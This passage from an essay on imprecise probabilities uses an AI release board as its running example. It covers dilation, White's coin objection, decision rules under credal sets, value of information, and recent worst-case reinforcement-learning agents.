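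Pedersen and Wheeler also proposed a stronger condition that they believed was necessary and sufficient for dilation. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, confirm that it is necessary but show that it is not sufficient. In their counterexample, a set of probability distributions meets the condition, but one of the two findings raises the event's lower probability from 1/4 to 3/11, so the new range does not contain the old one.

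On the exhaustive reading, the estimator in the safeguard example actually loses an opinion. They began with an exact answer about whether the monitor would fail, and after the filter fails they have no view on it at all. Their belief was partly imprecise from the start, though, because they never had an opinion about β. The test makes that missing opinion matter to the question about the monitor.

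On the partial reading, the spread may only mean that the estimator left a belief about dependence out of the report. Someone who thinks β lies between 0.03 and 0.05 gives the monitor a probability between 0.3 and 0.5 of failing once the filter has failed. This is less exact than 0.1, but much more informative than "between 0 and 1". Many people would expect an attack that beats one safeguard to be more likely to beat the other, and that belief alone rules out any probability below 0.1 that the monitor fails once the filter has. The board should therefore ask about dependence before concluding that the estimator has no opinion.

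Pedersen and Wheeler make a similar distinction between proper and improper dilation. Dilation is proper when the set correctly represents what the modeller knows about how the events are related, and improper when it leaves out some of that knowledge. A wide range that results from an unreported belief about dependence would be improper in this sense, although Pedersen and Wheeler are discussing how to build a model rather than how to read someone else's report.

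A range that has widened to cover everything from 0 to 1 is also hard to narrow. Suppose that after the filter fails, an alarm goes off, and this alarm is ten times as likely to go off if the monitor has failed too. The distribution that gave monitor failure a probability of 0 still gives it 0, the one that gave it 1 still gives it 1, and the others still fill the range between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem belief inertia. If the range had run from 0.01 to 0.99, the alarm would have moved it to between about 0.09 and 0.999.

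According to the encyclopedia, Walley accepts this consequence because he regards total ignorance as a trivial state of little use in practical problems. The philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that total ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief, and that narrower sets are always enough to model someone's beliefs, even if they describe them incompletely. In the safeguard example, an unreported belief that β lies between 0.001 and 0.099 would be enough for the alarm to have an effect.

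### The objection from reflection

The best-known objection to dilation comes from the philosopher Roger White. Eva and Stern present his two-coin example in *Comparative Opinion Loss*. The first coin is fair. The second has a black side and a grey side, and you have no information about its bias. Someone tosses both coins out of sight and then announces either that the first landed heads if and only if the second landed black (a "match"), or that the first landed heads if and only if the second landed grey (a "mismatch").

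Let b be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and assume the tosses are independent. A match is either heads and black or tails and grey, so its probability is b/2 + (1 − b)/2 = 1/2. The probability of heads is therefore (b/2) / (1/2) = b given a match, and 1 − b given a mismatch. Whichever announcement you hear, your probability for heads widens from 1/2 to the whole interval [0, 1], even though you know the coin is fair.

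White thinks this shows that something is wrong with imprecise probabilities. Under Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, people should defer now to the beliefs they expect to have after learning more. You know in advance that either announcement will leave you with the range from 0 to 1 for heads, so it seems you should adopt that range now. But then you would be ignoring your evidence that the coin is fair. The conflict is sharper in White's example than in the safeguard example, where the two possible results lead to different ranges.

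The usual reply is that the two future states look the same only because the interval for heads omits most of the information in the set of distributions. A distribution that started with b = 0.9 gives heads a probability of 0.9 after a match and 0.1 after a mismatch. A match and a mismatch each had a probability of 1/2, so the average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the probability the distribution gave heads before. Every distribution in the set obeys the reflection principle in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the updated sets differ even though their intervals for heads are identical.

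This reply also explains why the announcement is relevant. Hearing "match" would be strong evidence for heads to someone who knew that the second coin nearly always landed black, and strong evidence for tails to someone who knew it nearly always landed grey. The encyclopedia describes a group of people with different exact values of b. They all begin with 1/2 for heads and disagree after the announcement, though none has reasoned badly. If one person's belief can be indeterminate in the way a group's can, it is reasonable for that person's range to spread too.

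Pedersen and Wheeler object that both sides infer one kind of independence from another too quickly. With a single distribution, evidence that leaves an event's probability unchanged is independent of that event, but with a set of distributions, the lowest and highest probabilities can stay the same while the probabilities given by individual members change. Evidence can therefore be irrelevant to the range without being independent of the event. They describe a consistent model in which the fair toss and the announcement are dependent but the announcement doesn't change the estimate for heads. They offer it to show how flexible sets of distributions are, not as the correct model of White's coins.

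Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that the standard account of imprecise belief, as James Joyce defends it, still leads to inconsistent beliefs in White's case when combined with the reflection principle. If so, the account's defenders need either a good reason to reject the principle or must admit that the rational beliefs in this case are precise. The averaging reply shows that each member of the set obeys the principle, but that is enough only if the principle applies to members one at a time rather than to the belief as a whole.

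Dilation also challenges a result that I. J. Good published in 1967, roughly that free information never has negative expected value. Suppose you can pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Before the announcement, its expected profit is 10 cents, but after either announcement it ranges from a loss of 40 cents to a gain of 60 cents. A cautious person who buys only when the whole range is positive would buy the ticket before the announcement but refuse it after either one. Such a person might even pay not to hear the announcement. The averaging reply doesn't remove this difficulty, which comes from the rule the person uses to decide when the expected profit is a range.

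Giving up sets of probabilities would not be enough to avoid dilation. Eva and Stern study beliefs that consist only of comparisons, such as being at least as confident in one claim as in another, without numbers. They prove that a similar loss of opinion follows from a few basic norms for such comparisons. Someone with a single precise distribution can avoid it in White's example by making black and grey equally likely, but that means taking a definite view about a coin on which they have no evidence. Eva and Stern survey the norms one could abandon instead, without recommending any of these options.

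Wheeler, in *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities*, reaches a compatible conclusion about a wider group of updating problems. In his view, a theory built on lower expected values and the avoidance of sure loss escapes all the anomalies that the critics Gong and Meng described, except dilation.

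## Choosing between options under each reading

Natural extension gives the board a range of expected values for each option but doesn't determine which option to choose. Several rules turn such ranges into decisions. They lead to different choices in the release example, and some are safer than others when the report may be partial.

### Four decision rules

Maximality, the rule Walley endorsed, permits an option unless some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. The board compares the options in pairs. In each pair, the option with the wider release is better at p = 0.001 and worse at p = 0.02, so no option beats another under every distribution, and all three are permissible.

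E-admissibility, which Levi defends, permits an option only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. All three options also pass this test because each is best at some probability in the range.

The worst-case rule, also called gamma-maximin, selects the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest expected values are −1 for full release, −0.1 for limited release and 0 for holding back, so the rule selects holding back. Troffaes compares the rule to a game against nature, in which nature picks the distribution that hurts the player most.

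Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret under a distribution is the gap between its expected value and that of the best option under the same distribution. Full release has its largest regret, 1, at p = 0.02, where holding back is the best option. Limited release has its largest regret, 0.62, at p = 0.001, where it yields 0.28 and full release yields 0.9. Holding back also has its largest regret, 0.9, at p = 0.001. Minimax regret therefore picks limited release.

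A fifth approach takes a weighted average of each option's lowest and highest values (the highest are 0.9, 0.28 and 0). Full release wins if the weight on the lowest value is below about 0.41, limited release wins between 0.41 and 0.74, and holding back wins above that. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, insists that the context of the decision has to justify the weight, since the range doesn't determine it.

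Every option's value falls or stays level as p rises, so the worst-case rule depends only on the upper end of the range and would make the same choice if the lower end were 0 or 1.5%. Minimax regret depends on both ends, which sometimes gives odd results. If the estimator had reported 0.1% to 1.6%, the largest regret for full release would be 0.6, just under the 0.62 for limited release, so minimax regret would favor full release.

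### Where maximality and E-admissibility disagree

With two options, maximality and E-admissibility always agree. With three, an option can survive every pairwise comparison without being the best of the three under any distribution. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, gives an example. One bet wins $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, a second bet does the reverse, and the third option is to abstain. The hypothesis can have any probability from 0 to 1. The expected values of the two bets add up to $10, so at least one of them is worth $5 or more. Abstaining is therefore never best, and E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality still permits abstaining, because neither bet beats it under every distribution.

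Levi then changes the payoffs to a gain of $45 and a loss of $55. Both bets now have an expected value of −$5 when the probability is one half, so abstaining is best at that probability and E-admissibility permits it. Maximality gives the same answer in both versions, which Levi considers a serious defect.

The release decision would have this structure if limited release brought a benefit of 0.1 instead of 0.3, making its value 0.1 − 20p. Full release would be best below p = 0.01 and holding back would be best above it, so limited release would never be best, but neither alternative would beat it at every value of p. A board that could decide by lottery would have a further reason to reject limited release, because a 20% chance of full release, with the system otherwise held back, is worth 0.2 − 20p, which is 0.1 more at every value of p. Walley thinks decision makers can usually add such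 lotteries to their options, in which case the two rules agree. Levi thinks they usually can't, and a board asked to approve a release by lottery would probably agree with him.

### What survives when the set shrinks

On the partial reading, the board needs to know which conclusions from the reported set S also hold for B, the estimator's full belief set. That depends on whether a conclusion is about every distribution in the set or only some of them.

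Let C be any claim that is true or false of a single distribution, such as "catastrophe is at most 2% likely" or "full release has a higher expected value than limited release". Suppose B is a non-empty subset of S.

- If C is true of every distribution in S, it is true of every distribution in B. Proof: take any distribution in B. Since B ⊆ S, it is also in S, so C is true of it.
- If C is true of some distribution in S, it may be true of none in B. Proof by example: let S be the range 0.001 to 0.02, let B be 0.001 to 0.008, and let C be "holding back is the best option". C is true at 0.018, which is in S, but holding back is best only above 0.015, so C is false throughout B.

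Upper and lower bounds on a risk are claims about every distribution in the set, so they hold under both readings. So do findings that one option beats another throughout the set, and rejections by maximality or E-admissibility. Maximality rejects an option when one particular rival beats it under every distribution, while E-admissibility requires only that some rival beat it under each distribution, not necessarily the same one each time.

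Under E-admissibility, "either option is permissible" means that each option is best under some distribution in the set. Under maximality, it means that for each option, every rival fails to beat it under at least one distribution in the set. In both cases, those distributions may lie outside B. A board that hears "0.1% to 2%" and concludes that it may choose any of the three options has relied on the exhaustive reading. On the partial reading, it can conclude only that the report does not rule any of them out.

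Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022) build this caution into their method in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*. They start from a few options that a person is known to reject and work out which others the person must also reject. If several options remain, they do not treat all of them as chosen, because there is not enough information to decide among them. In their view, careful decision makers reject an option only when the stated information implies that they should, which in practice means using the largest set of distributions that fits that information.

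If B contains a single hidden distribution, the list that either rule returns always includes the best choice, whichever distribution in the set is the true one, according to *Skeptical inferences in multi-label ranking with sets of probabilities* (2022). The board can safely discard options off the list, but it needs more information to choose among those on it.

The table applies the four rules to the reported range and to three narrower beliefs that the estimator might hold without reporting them.

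| Rule | Reported: 0.1% to 2% | Belief: 0.1% to 0.8% | Belief: 0.5% to 1.2% | Belief: 1.6% to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | All three | Full release | Full or limited release | Holding back |
| E-admissibility | All three | Full release | Full or limited release | Holding back |
| Worst-case rule | Holding back | Full release | Limited release | Holding back |
| Minimax regret | Limited release | Full release | Full release | Holding back |

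A narrower belief can only remove options in the first two rows, but in the last two it can replace the recommended option with one not previously recommended. If the estimator's unreported belief is that p is at most 0.008, the lowest values become 0.2 for full release, 0.14 for limited release and 0 for holding back, which reverses the worst-case ranking of the three options. Troffaes notes this difference between the rules, observing that the worst-case rule usually selects one option even in complete ignorance.

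The guarantees from a worst-case analysis still hold under the partial reading, but the ranking of the options may not. Limited release is worth at least −0.1 under every distribution in S, so the same is true for B. Similarly, its regret can't exceed 0.62 anywhere in B. The ranking may change because narrowing the set can improve one option's guarantee much more than another's. In the example, the guarantee for full release rose by 1.2, while the guarantee for holding back didn't change. A board can therefore report its guarantees under either reading, but it should say that the ranking assumes the report is exhaustive.

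For an inner set, where S ⊆ B, the pattern reverses. A claim that holds for some distribution in S also holds for some distribution in B, but a claim that holds for every distribution in S may fail elsewhere in B. The estimator who lists 0.2%, 0.5% and 1.2% as examples but also takes 3% seriously illustrates this. Limited release beats holding back at all three listed values, so holding back is neither maximal nor E-admissible over S. At 3%, however, limited release is worth −0.3 and holding back is the best option. Full release is still E-admissible over B, because the estimator takes 0.2% seriously. A board that mistakes a list of examples for an outer set may therefore discard the safest option without justification.

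The readings also differ in how much one decision constrains the next. Suppose the board faces two similar systems with the same payoffs and the same reported range. If the range loosely describes one hidden probability that applies to both, it can't be right to release one fully and hold back the other. Levi argues that a person committed to a single probability must choose as if the same number applied in every decision, even before working out that number. Someone whose belief is indeterminate has no such commitment, as in the Ellsberg choices.

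### Asking the estimator and testing the system

When the report leaves the choice open, the board can question the estimator further or gather new evidence about the system. On the exhaustive reading, questions about the current belief are pointless, because the estimator has already reported all of it. (Questions may still prompt new thinking, but that would change the belief.) On the partial reading, a single question, such as "Do you think it is below 0.8%?", could settle the decision, and asking it takes far less effort than a new round of safety tests. Levi mentions that people who can't identify their own probabilities may consult a statistician or decision theorist to draw them out, though this may not succeed in time.

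A truthful answer cannot lower the best guarantee available to the board. When S shrinks to B, each option's lowest value rises or stays the same, so the highest of those lowest values does too. In the example, the best guarantee stays at 0 if the answer is "above 1.6%" and rises to 0.2 if it is "below 0.8%".

New evidence is riskier in this respect because updating changes the probabilities in the set rather than only removing some of them. In White's coin example, the cautious person who refused the 40-cent ticket after the announcement gave up a guaranteed expected profit of 10 cents.

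That loss disappears if the person can commit to a plan in advance. Iskandar defines the value of information under a rule as the value of the best plan that can respond to the information, minus the value of the best fixed choice. This value is never negative, because a plan can ignore the information. In the coin example, "buy the ticket whatever the announcement" has an expected profit of exactly 10 cents under every distribution in the set. The person gives up that expected profit only by reconsidering after the announcement with the worst-case rule.

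A test could help the board choose. Suppose, for illustration, that it raises an alarm with probability 0.9 if full release would end in catastrophe and 0.1 if it would not. If there is no alarm, the range for p falls to between about 0.0001 and 0.0023, and full release is best throughout that range. If there is an alarm, the range becomes roughly 0.0089 to 0.155, and limited release is better than full release throughout. Both results hold under either reading, because they apply to every distribution in the updated set, and updating an outer set gives another outer set.

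This test is worth a great deal to a board that uses the worst-case rule. The board can plan to release fully if the test raises no alarm and hold back if it does. The plan's expected value is 0.9(1 − p) − 99 × 0.1p, or 0.9 − 10.8p, which is at least 0.684 over the reported range. Without the test, the best expected value the board can guarantee is 0, so the test is worth 0.684.

The value of the test varies widely across the credal set. At p = 0.001, the board would release fully without the test, which adds only about 0.0014. At p = 0.015, the test adds 0.738. If the test cost 0.3, it would be worth buying only if p were above about 0.0045. On the partial reading, the estimator may already have a view about whether p is above that threshold, so the board should ask before buying the test. On the exhaustive reading, the estimator has no such view, so the board needs a decision rule for buying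 the test as well as for the release.

Iskandar warns that information can be worth more under the worst-case rule than under any individual probability in the set, so its worst-case value should not be treated as the top of the range across those probabilities. In his example, two actions each gain 1 in a different state of the world and lose 1 in the other, and the states can have any probabilities. A person with a precise probability would value knowing the true state at 1 at most. Under the worst-case rule, each action guarantees only −1, while knowing the state guarantees 1, so the information is worth 2. If the person may toss a fair coin to choose between the actions, the guarantee without information rises to 0 and the information is worth only 1.

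### Machines that plan against a set

Researchers have recently built AI agents that use the worst-case rule and measured its benefits and drawbacks in experiments. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision making for agents whose hypotheses can't include an exact model of the world they act in. Such an agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them and an unweighted set of models where it has none. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind, for simple repeated choices.

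Their agent has an unusual way of updating. Each model in its set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale factor λ and an offset b, and gives a payoff f the value

λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b

When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent adds to b what it would have earned in them under that model, and then rescales the whole set. This keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan. With the 40-cent ticket, the agent would count the expected profit from both announcements even after hearing one. If it planned to buy either way, the total is 10 cents under every distribution, so it still buys.

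In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chose between two levers, or "arms", that pay 1 or nothing. It knew only that the first arm's probability of paying was between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism, possibly a hostile one, could reset both probabilities at every step. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per step, and would not have switched however often the first arm paid. At worst, this averages 0.3 less per step than the better arm, whereas always pulling the first arm could average 0.5 less. Each comparison agent began certain of one combination of the ranges' endpoints, which led some to choose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second.

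A second experiment added a trap. One arm gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to learn which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also had some chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm was better but no probability for whether the world was risky. The ordinary Bayesian agents started with a definite probability that the world was risky.

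| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action that looked best. A version that explored by sampling from its beliefs did about as badly when it wrongly expected safety, with a catastrophe rate of 0.645. In dangerous worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with a correct forecast and far better than one with a badly wrong forecast. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the well-informed Bayesian agent. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret there, so a regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 such pulls.

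Both designs assume the exhaustive reading, although Aryal and colleagues don't use the term. The agent treats its set as everything anyone can tell it about the payoffs or the danger, and it cannot ask for more. This assumption is appropriate for the first experiment, which stipulates that past rewards are no guide to the next step. It matters more in the second experiment. If the designer privately believed that only 1% of worlds are risky, the unweighted set would report only part of that belief, and in mostly safe worlds the omission would raise the median regret from 0.4 to 39.6. If that belief were badly wrong, however, omitting it would have prevented most of the catastrophes.

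These are small demonstrations. The software works with only a finite number of outcomes and a few hypotheses, and it does not yet handle tasks where actions change the agent's situation over several steps. Regret also grows in proportion to the number of steps.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* applies the worst-case rule to credal sets built from training data and adds a second kind of caution. The ordinary worst-case rule still averages across outcomes, so it can accept a severe risk once the probability is well known. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues therefore judge each prediction by its conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst few per cent of losses, and pick the prediction for which this average is lowest under the least favourable distribution in the set.

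They tried this on a simulated driving task. A short route crosses three hazardous cells, and a longer route is safe. The short route gives a better reward on average but ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. The agent plans from a fixed data set with only a few observations of each hazardous cell. An agent that maximised expected reward always took the short route. An agent that guarded against bad outcomes but relied on a single estimate also took it when the data contained no crash, because it estimated the danger at zero. The agent with a credal set never crashed.

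The set protects this agent because a lack of recorded crashes is weak evidence of safety. If nobody has crashed in k visits to a cell, a crash probability of q explains the data (1 − q)^k times as well as a probability of zero does. With five visits and an illustrative cut-off of 0.5, every value of q up to about 0.13 stays in the set. More observations shrink the set, but by then the crash risk is well established, so the second kind of caution still rules out the short route.

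The method also did well on medical images that the researchers corrupted to different degrees. Its average loss in the worst cases was no higher than the rival methods' at every level of corruption, and it lost little average performance on the cleaner images. The method depends on how well the underlying network represents the images, and there is no formal guarantee that its sets contain the truth.

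Here, too, the agent treats its set as exhaustive, although the set leaves out anything the engineers know from other sources, such as why a cell is marked as hazardous. Some of the agent's caution may also come from the engineers' choice of cut-off rather than a lack of evidence.

### Caution about an unfinished report

The worst-case rule makes a board more cautious as the upper end of the range rises. It is less clear whether this is reasonable when the range is wide only because the estimator stopped early.

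The first objection is the reversal in the release example. If the estimator believes that p is below 0.8%, holding back forgoes between 0.2 and 0.9 in expected value only because the report omits a sentence. Steele's argument about the Ellsberg choices also applies, because a precise but unstated belief gives no basis for a special dislike of wide ranges.

The worst-case rule can even pick an option that is not the best under any probability in the range. In Troffaes' main example, a coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%, and the rule chooses a sure payment of 2.35 over several gambles. One gamble pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. At least one of these two always has an expected value of 2.4 or more, whatever the probability of heads. A person with a hidden precise belief would therefore do better with one of them, although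 they may not know which.

Critics also object that the rule responds too little to how much is known. According to *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011), it usually selects a single option regardless of the degree of uncertainty. Walley is among the sources for the criticism that it is too conservative. In the release example, the rule holds the system back whether the reported range is 0.1% to 2% or 0% to 100%. An estimator could therefore block any release with these payoffs by reporting 0% to 100% without analysing the risk.

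On the other hand, the board has to act on its own beliefs, not the estimator's. If the report is the board's only evidence and it can't ask for more, the range may describe the board's belief exhaustively even though it describes the estimator's only partially. The board is then as uncertain about p as it would be if the estimator had nothing to add. Iskandar considers the worst-case rule suitable for a regulator who requires a conclusion to hold under every distribution still compatible with the evidence. Such a regulator has no reason to care why the range is wide.

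Incentives are another reason for caution. When a developer's own staff produce the estimate, they can usually complete the report more easily than an outsider can guess what they left out, and they have a reason to complete it if an unfinished report delays the release. If the board instead filled the gap with a moderate guess, a developer with bad news near the top of the range would gain by keeping the report vague.

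The trap experiment partly supports both sides. Ignoring a correct belief that danger was rare worsened outcomes, but acting on an incorrect one worsened them much more. The weight each result deserves depends on how reliable the estimator's unreported opinions are, which the width of the range does not show.

The case for caution is strongest while the board can still ask the estimator whether there is anything to add to the range. Holding back for a week loses a small part of the benefit and leaves every option open, whereas a full release that ends in catastrophe can't be undone. The case is weaker if the short delay becomes a permanent refusal and nobody has asked the estimator. If the estimator replies that there is nothing to add, the range is exhaustive and Steele's objection no longer applies. The board may still hold back, but since all three options are permissible under both maximality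 and E-admissibility, it would be choosing caution as a policy, not because the estimate requires it.

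## Whether a rational estimator can lack a more precise belief

Some philosophers think that a fully rational person never has indeterminate beliefs. If they are right, the board can argue as follows about any range it receives:

1. A range is exhaustive only if the belief behind it is indeterminate.
2. A perfectly rational estimator has no indeterminate beliefs.
3. So an honest range from a perfectly rational estimator is always partial.

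Premise 1 follows from the definitions of the two readings, so the dispute is about premise 2, which Elga (2010) defends in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. Even if premise 2 is true, the board can infer little from it about a particular expert. A real expert may fall short of perfect rationality by having an indeterminate belief, and a range could describe that belief exhaustively. Elga also allows that the same evidence might permit several precise probabilities. In that case, the board couldn't work out the expert's number even if it had all the evidence.

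### Evidence that supports no particular number

Elga gives a good example of the evidence that leads people to reject premise 2. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to see what could justify a 54% probability that the next object will be toothpaste, rather than 18% or 91%. Scarce evidence alone doesn't cause this problem. Hardly anyone has evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but 50% is clearly about right because even and odd are symmetric possibilities. With the bag, there is no such symmetry and there are no useful statistics.

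The argument for indeterminate belief is then:

1. A rational degree of belief is no more definite than the evidence justifies.
2. Some evidence doesn't justify any one probability over its neighbours.
3. So a rational person with only such evidence has no single probability.

The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, thinks the right response to incomplete or ambiguous evidence is to keep every distribution that the evidence doesn't exclude. Walley considers lack of information the most important source of imprecision. Conflicting evidence can also cause imprecision.

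The arguments for imprecise belief are meant to apply even to an estimator without human limitations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Kaplan argues that exact probabilities for every hypothesis would be the wrong ideal even for someone capable of assigning them, because such a person would not be giving the evidence its due. In the example of the stranger's bag, a faster computer would not provide any more evidence about what the bag contains.

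A defender of precision can deny that belief must be no more definite than the evidence justifies. If the evidence permits several probabilities, perhaps a rational person may adopt one of them. But that person must then hold a number while admitting that the evidence favours it no more than the others.

Choosing a neutral distribution doesn't reliably avoid that problem. Chandler points out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that no single distribution can be neutral about both a quantity and its reciprocal. Suppose someone knows only that a 60-mile drive took between one and two hours. If they spread their probability evenly over the possible times, the chance that it took less than 80 minutes is 1/3. But taking less than 80 minutes means averaging over 45 miles per hour, and if they instead spread their probability evenly over the possible average speeds, from 30 to 60, the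 chance of that is 1/2. A credal set can include both distributions.

### The AI pause and the argument from arbitrariness

Indeterminate belief may also be reasonable when there are many considerations and no obvious way to weigh them. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) gives the example of whether working for a pause in AI development lowers or raises existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

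A pause could let safety research catch up and give governments time to prepare. It could also come too early, when AI systems are still too different from the dangerous ones for safety research on them to help much. Computing power and better algorithms might accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. The developers most willing to obey a pause may be the most careful ones, which would give less careful developers time to catch up.

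Suppose an estimator thinks about all this for a long time and still can't say which effect is likelier. If someone insisted on an answer, the estimator would say that a pause lowers the risk, but the answer feels arbitrary. DiGiovanni's argument has roughly these steps:

1. An estimator should not adopt one way of weighing the considerations over another without a reason.
2. On some questions, evidence and reflection exclude some weightings but give no reason to choose among the rest.
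3. The remaining weightings disagree about which outcome is likelier.
4. So on those questions the estimator should not judge either outcome likelier, and should not judge them equally likely.

The argument also rules out "equally likely", because that is a definite verdict that only some of the weightings support. DiGiovanni is not confident that the pause question has this structure and uses it only as an illustration. The argument is about what the estimator believes, and DiGiovanni explicitly sets aside whether someone who believes 40% should report "35% to 45%".

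Critics can answer that a hunch is itself a reason. Mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before they can prove it, and an experienced estimator's inclination to say "lowers" might be reliable in the same way. DiGiovanni replies that intuitions can be systematically wrong in unfamiliar areas, and cites research in which undergraduates' forecasts were less accurate than random guesses. The estimator may be unable to say whether the hunch is more likely to be right or wrong without knowing how to weigh that possibility against the reasons for trusting it. This reply is more convincing for questions like the pause, where nobody has a record of correct answers, than for questions on which the estimator has often been tested.

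### Insensitivity to mild sweetening

An indeterminate belief differs from an exact 50% in how it responds to a small extra reason for one side, which philosophers call a mild sweetening. DiGiovanni imagines someone who gives a little weight to the nearly 34,000 people who signed an open letter calling for a pause, and then learns the number has reached 40,000. If this person had thought a pause exactly as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, they should now think it more likely to lower it, but if their belief was indeterminate, the extra signatures need not lead them to that conclusion.

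For example, suppose the estimator's credal set gives "a pause lowers the risk" a probability between 0.45 and 0.65, and the extra signatures are 1.05 times as likely if that statement is true. Updating every distribution in the set moves the range to about 0.46 to 0.66. The estimator has taken the evidence into account, but the range still includes 0.5. Raising the lower end to 0.5 would take evidence that is 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, times as likely if a pause lowers the risk. It would take at least five independent pieces of evidence as strong as the signatures to reach that ratio, because 1.05⁴ is about 1.216 and 1.05⁵ is about 1.28.

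Research may also fail to settle the comparison. DiGiovanni warns that studying only the tractable parts of the pause question may leave the answer as indeterminate as before, because it still depends on the intractable parts.

This insensitivity results from indeterminate belief, but it can't prove that such belief is rational. Someone with a precise but unstable belief can seem similar. If an hour of more thought could move their probability ten points in either direction, they won't regard 6,000 signatures as decisive either. But they always have a best guess, and the signatures shift it.

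A partial report can hide such a shift. Suppose the estimator reports 0.45 to 0.65 but actually believes 0.49. The signatures raise this belief to about 0.502, so the estimator now thinks a pause is more likely than not to lower the risk. The updated range still includes 0.5, so a board that assumed the range was exhaustive would wrongly conclude that the estimator still had no view either way.

### Arbitrary endpoints

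If 0.5 is an arbitrary number, then the endpoints of a range from 0.45 to 0.65 seem arbitrary too, and the range replaces one arbitrary number with two. DiGiovanni accepts that the endpoints are partly arbitrary, arguing that real beliefs have vague boundaries. There may be no fact about whether 0.42 belongs in the range, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap. Decisions sometimes require a formal boundary anyway, and DiGiovanni argues that drawing one is still less arbitrary than choosing a single probability.

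In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding, 2026), Magnus Vinding argues that vague boundaries cause more trouble than this when combined with maximality, because a tiny change in the boundary can turn a complete lack of preference into a full preference. The release example has such a jump. Maximality permits only full release if the range is 0.1% to 0.87%, but also permits limited release if the range is 0.1% to 0.88%.

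Vinding prefers rules that change gradually, such as comparing the midpoints of the options' expected-value ranges. By that measure full release leads limited release by about 0.31 in both cases. However, one critic objected that adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse the ranking. Vinding gives an example with four distributions:

| | Expected values under the four distributions | Midpoint of the range |
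|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| Option B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −1 |
| Background | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| A plus background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −1 |
| B plus background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

A has the higher midpoint when the background is excluded, but B has the higher midpoint when it is included, even though the background does not change the difference between A and B under any distribution. Vinding suggests that this may be acceptable, because the background changes which distributions produce the best and worst totals. It would be awkward for a board, since its release decision could depend on unrelated matters that its choice would not affect.

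The objection that endpoints are arbitrary affects only the exhaustive reading. If the estimator's full belief has vague boundaries, it may not match any interval with exact endpoints, but a partial report only has to contain it. An estimator who is unsure whether 0.42 belongs in the range can report 0.4 as the lower endpoint, though the wider range rules out fewer options. If beliefs are usually vague, most reported ranges are probably partial for this reason alone, even when the estimator has no precise belief.

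### How much an indeterminate belief permits

Some critics reject indeterminate belief because, combined with maximality, it permits too much. DiGiovanni discusses an example from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who compares a charity that distributes malaria nets with one that grants wishes to sick children. The nets save lives, but may also affect population growth, natural resources, technology and eventually the risk of extinction. For someone who cares equally about everyone who will ever live, some plausible ways of weighing these effects favour the wishes, so maximality permits either donation.

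DiGiovanni replies that ordinary goals cause no such difficulty. For example, wandering blindly into a road is more dangerous than using the pavement under every plausible distribution. If maximality gives little guidance about the whole future of the universe, the goal may be too ambitious, and disliking the result is not a good reason to change one's beliefs. On the partial reading, a simpler answer to the objection is that a report permitting too many options may just be incomplete.

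A 2026 competition invited objections to DiGiovanni's wider argument that people with such impartial goals can't justify preferring any action to any other. One winning entry, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions*, argues that indeterminate beliefs support more preferences than DiGiovanni allows. If an action is not best under any distribution in the set, some lottery over the other actions usually beats it under every distribution. For example, a lottery between full release and holding back beat limited release when the benefit of limited release was only 0.1. The entry proposes eliminating such actions and choosing one that is uniquely best under at least one distribution.

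According to the organiser's account, *Results cluelessness critiques competition* (Aldred, 2026), one judge admired the argument but thought that being best under a single distribution gives an action very weak support, because the same action could be terrible under another. The competition received 76 essays, and Aldred reports that the judges' minds had "not been significantly changed". This is weak evidence about who is right, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges.

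### Whether every choice reveals a best guess

Because the board has to do something with its system, even if only wait, some people conclude that an estimator or a board always has a best guess, which can be inferred from its choices.

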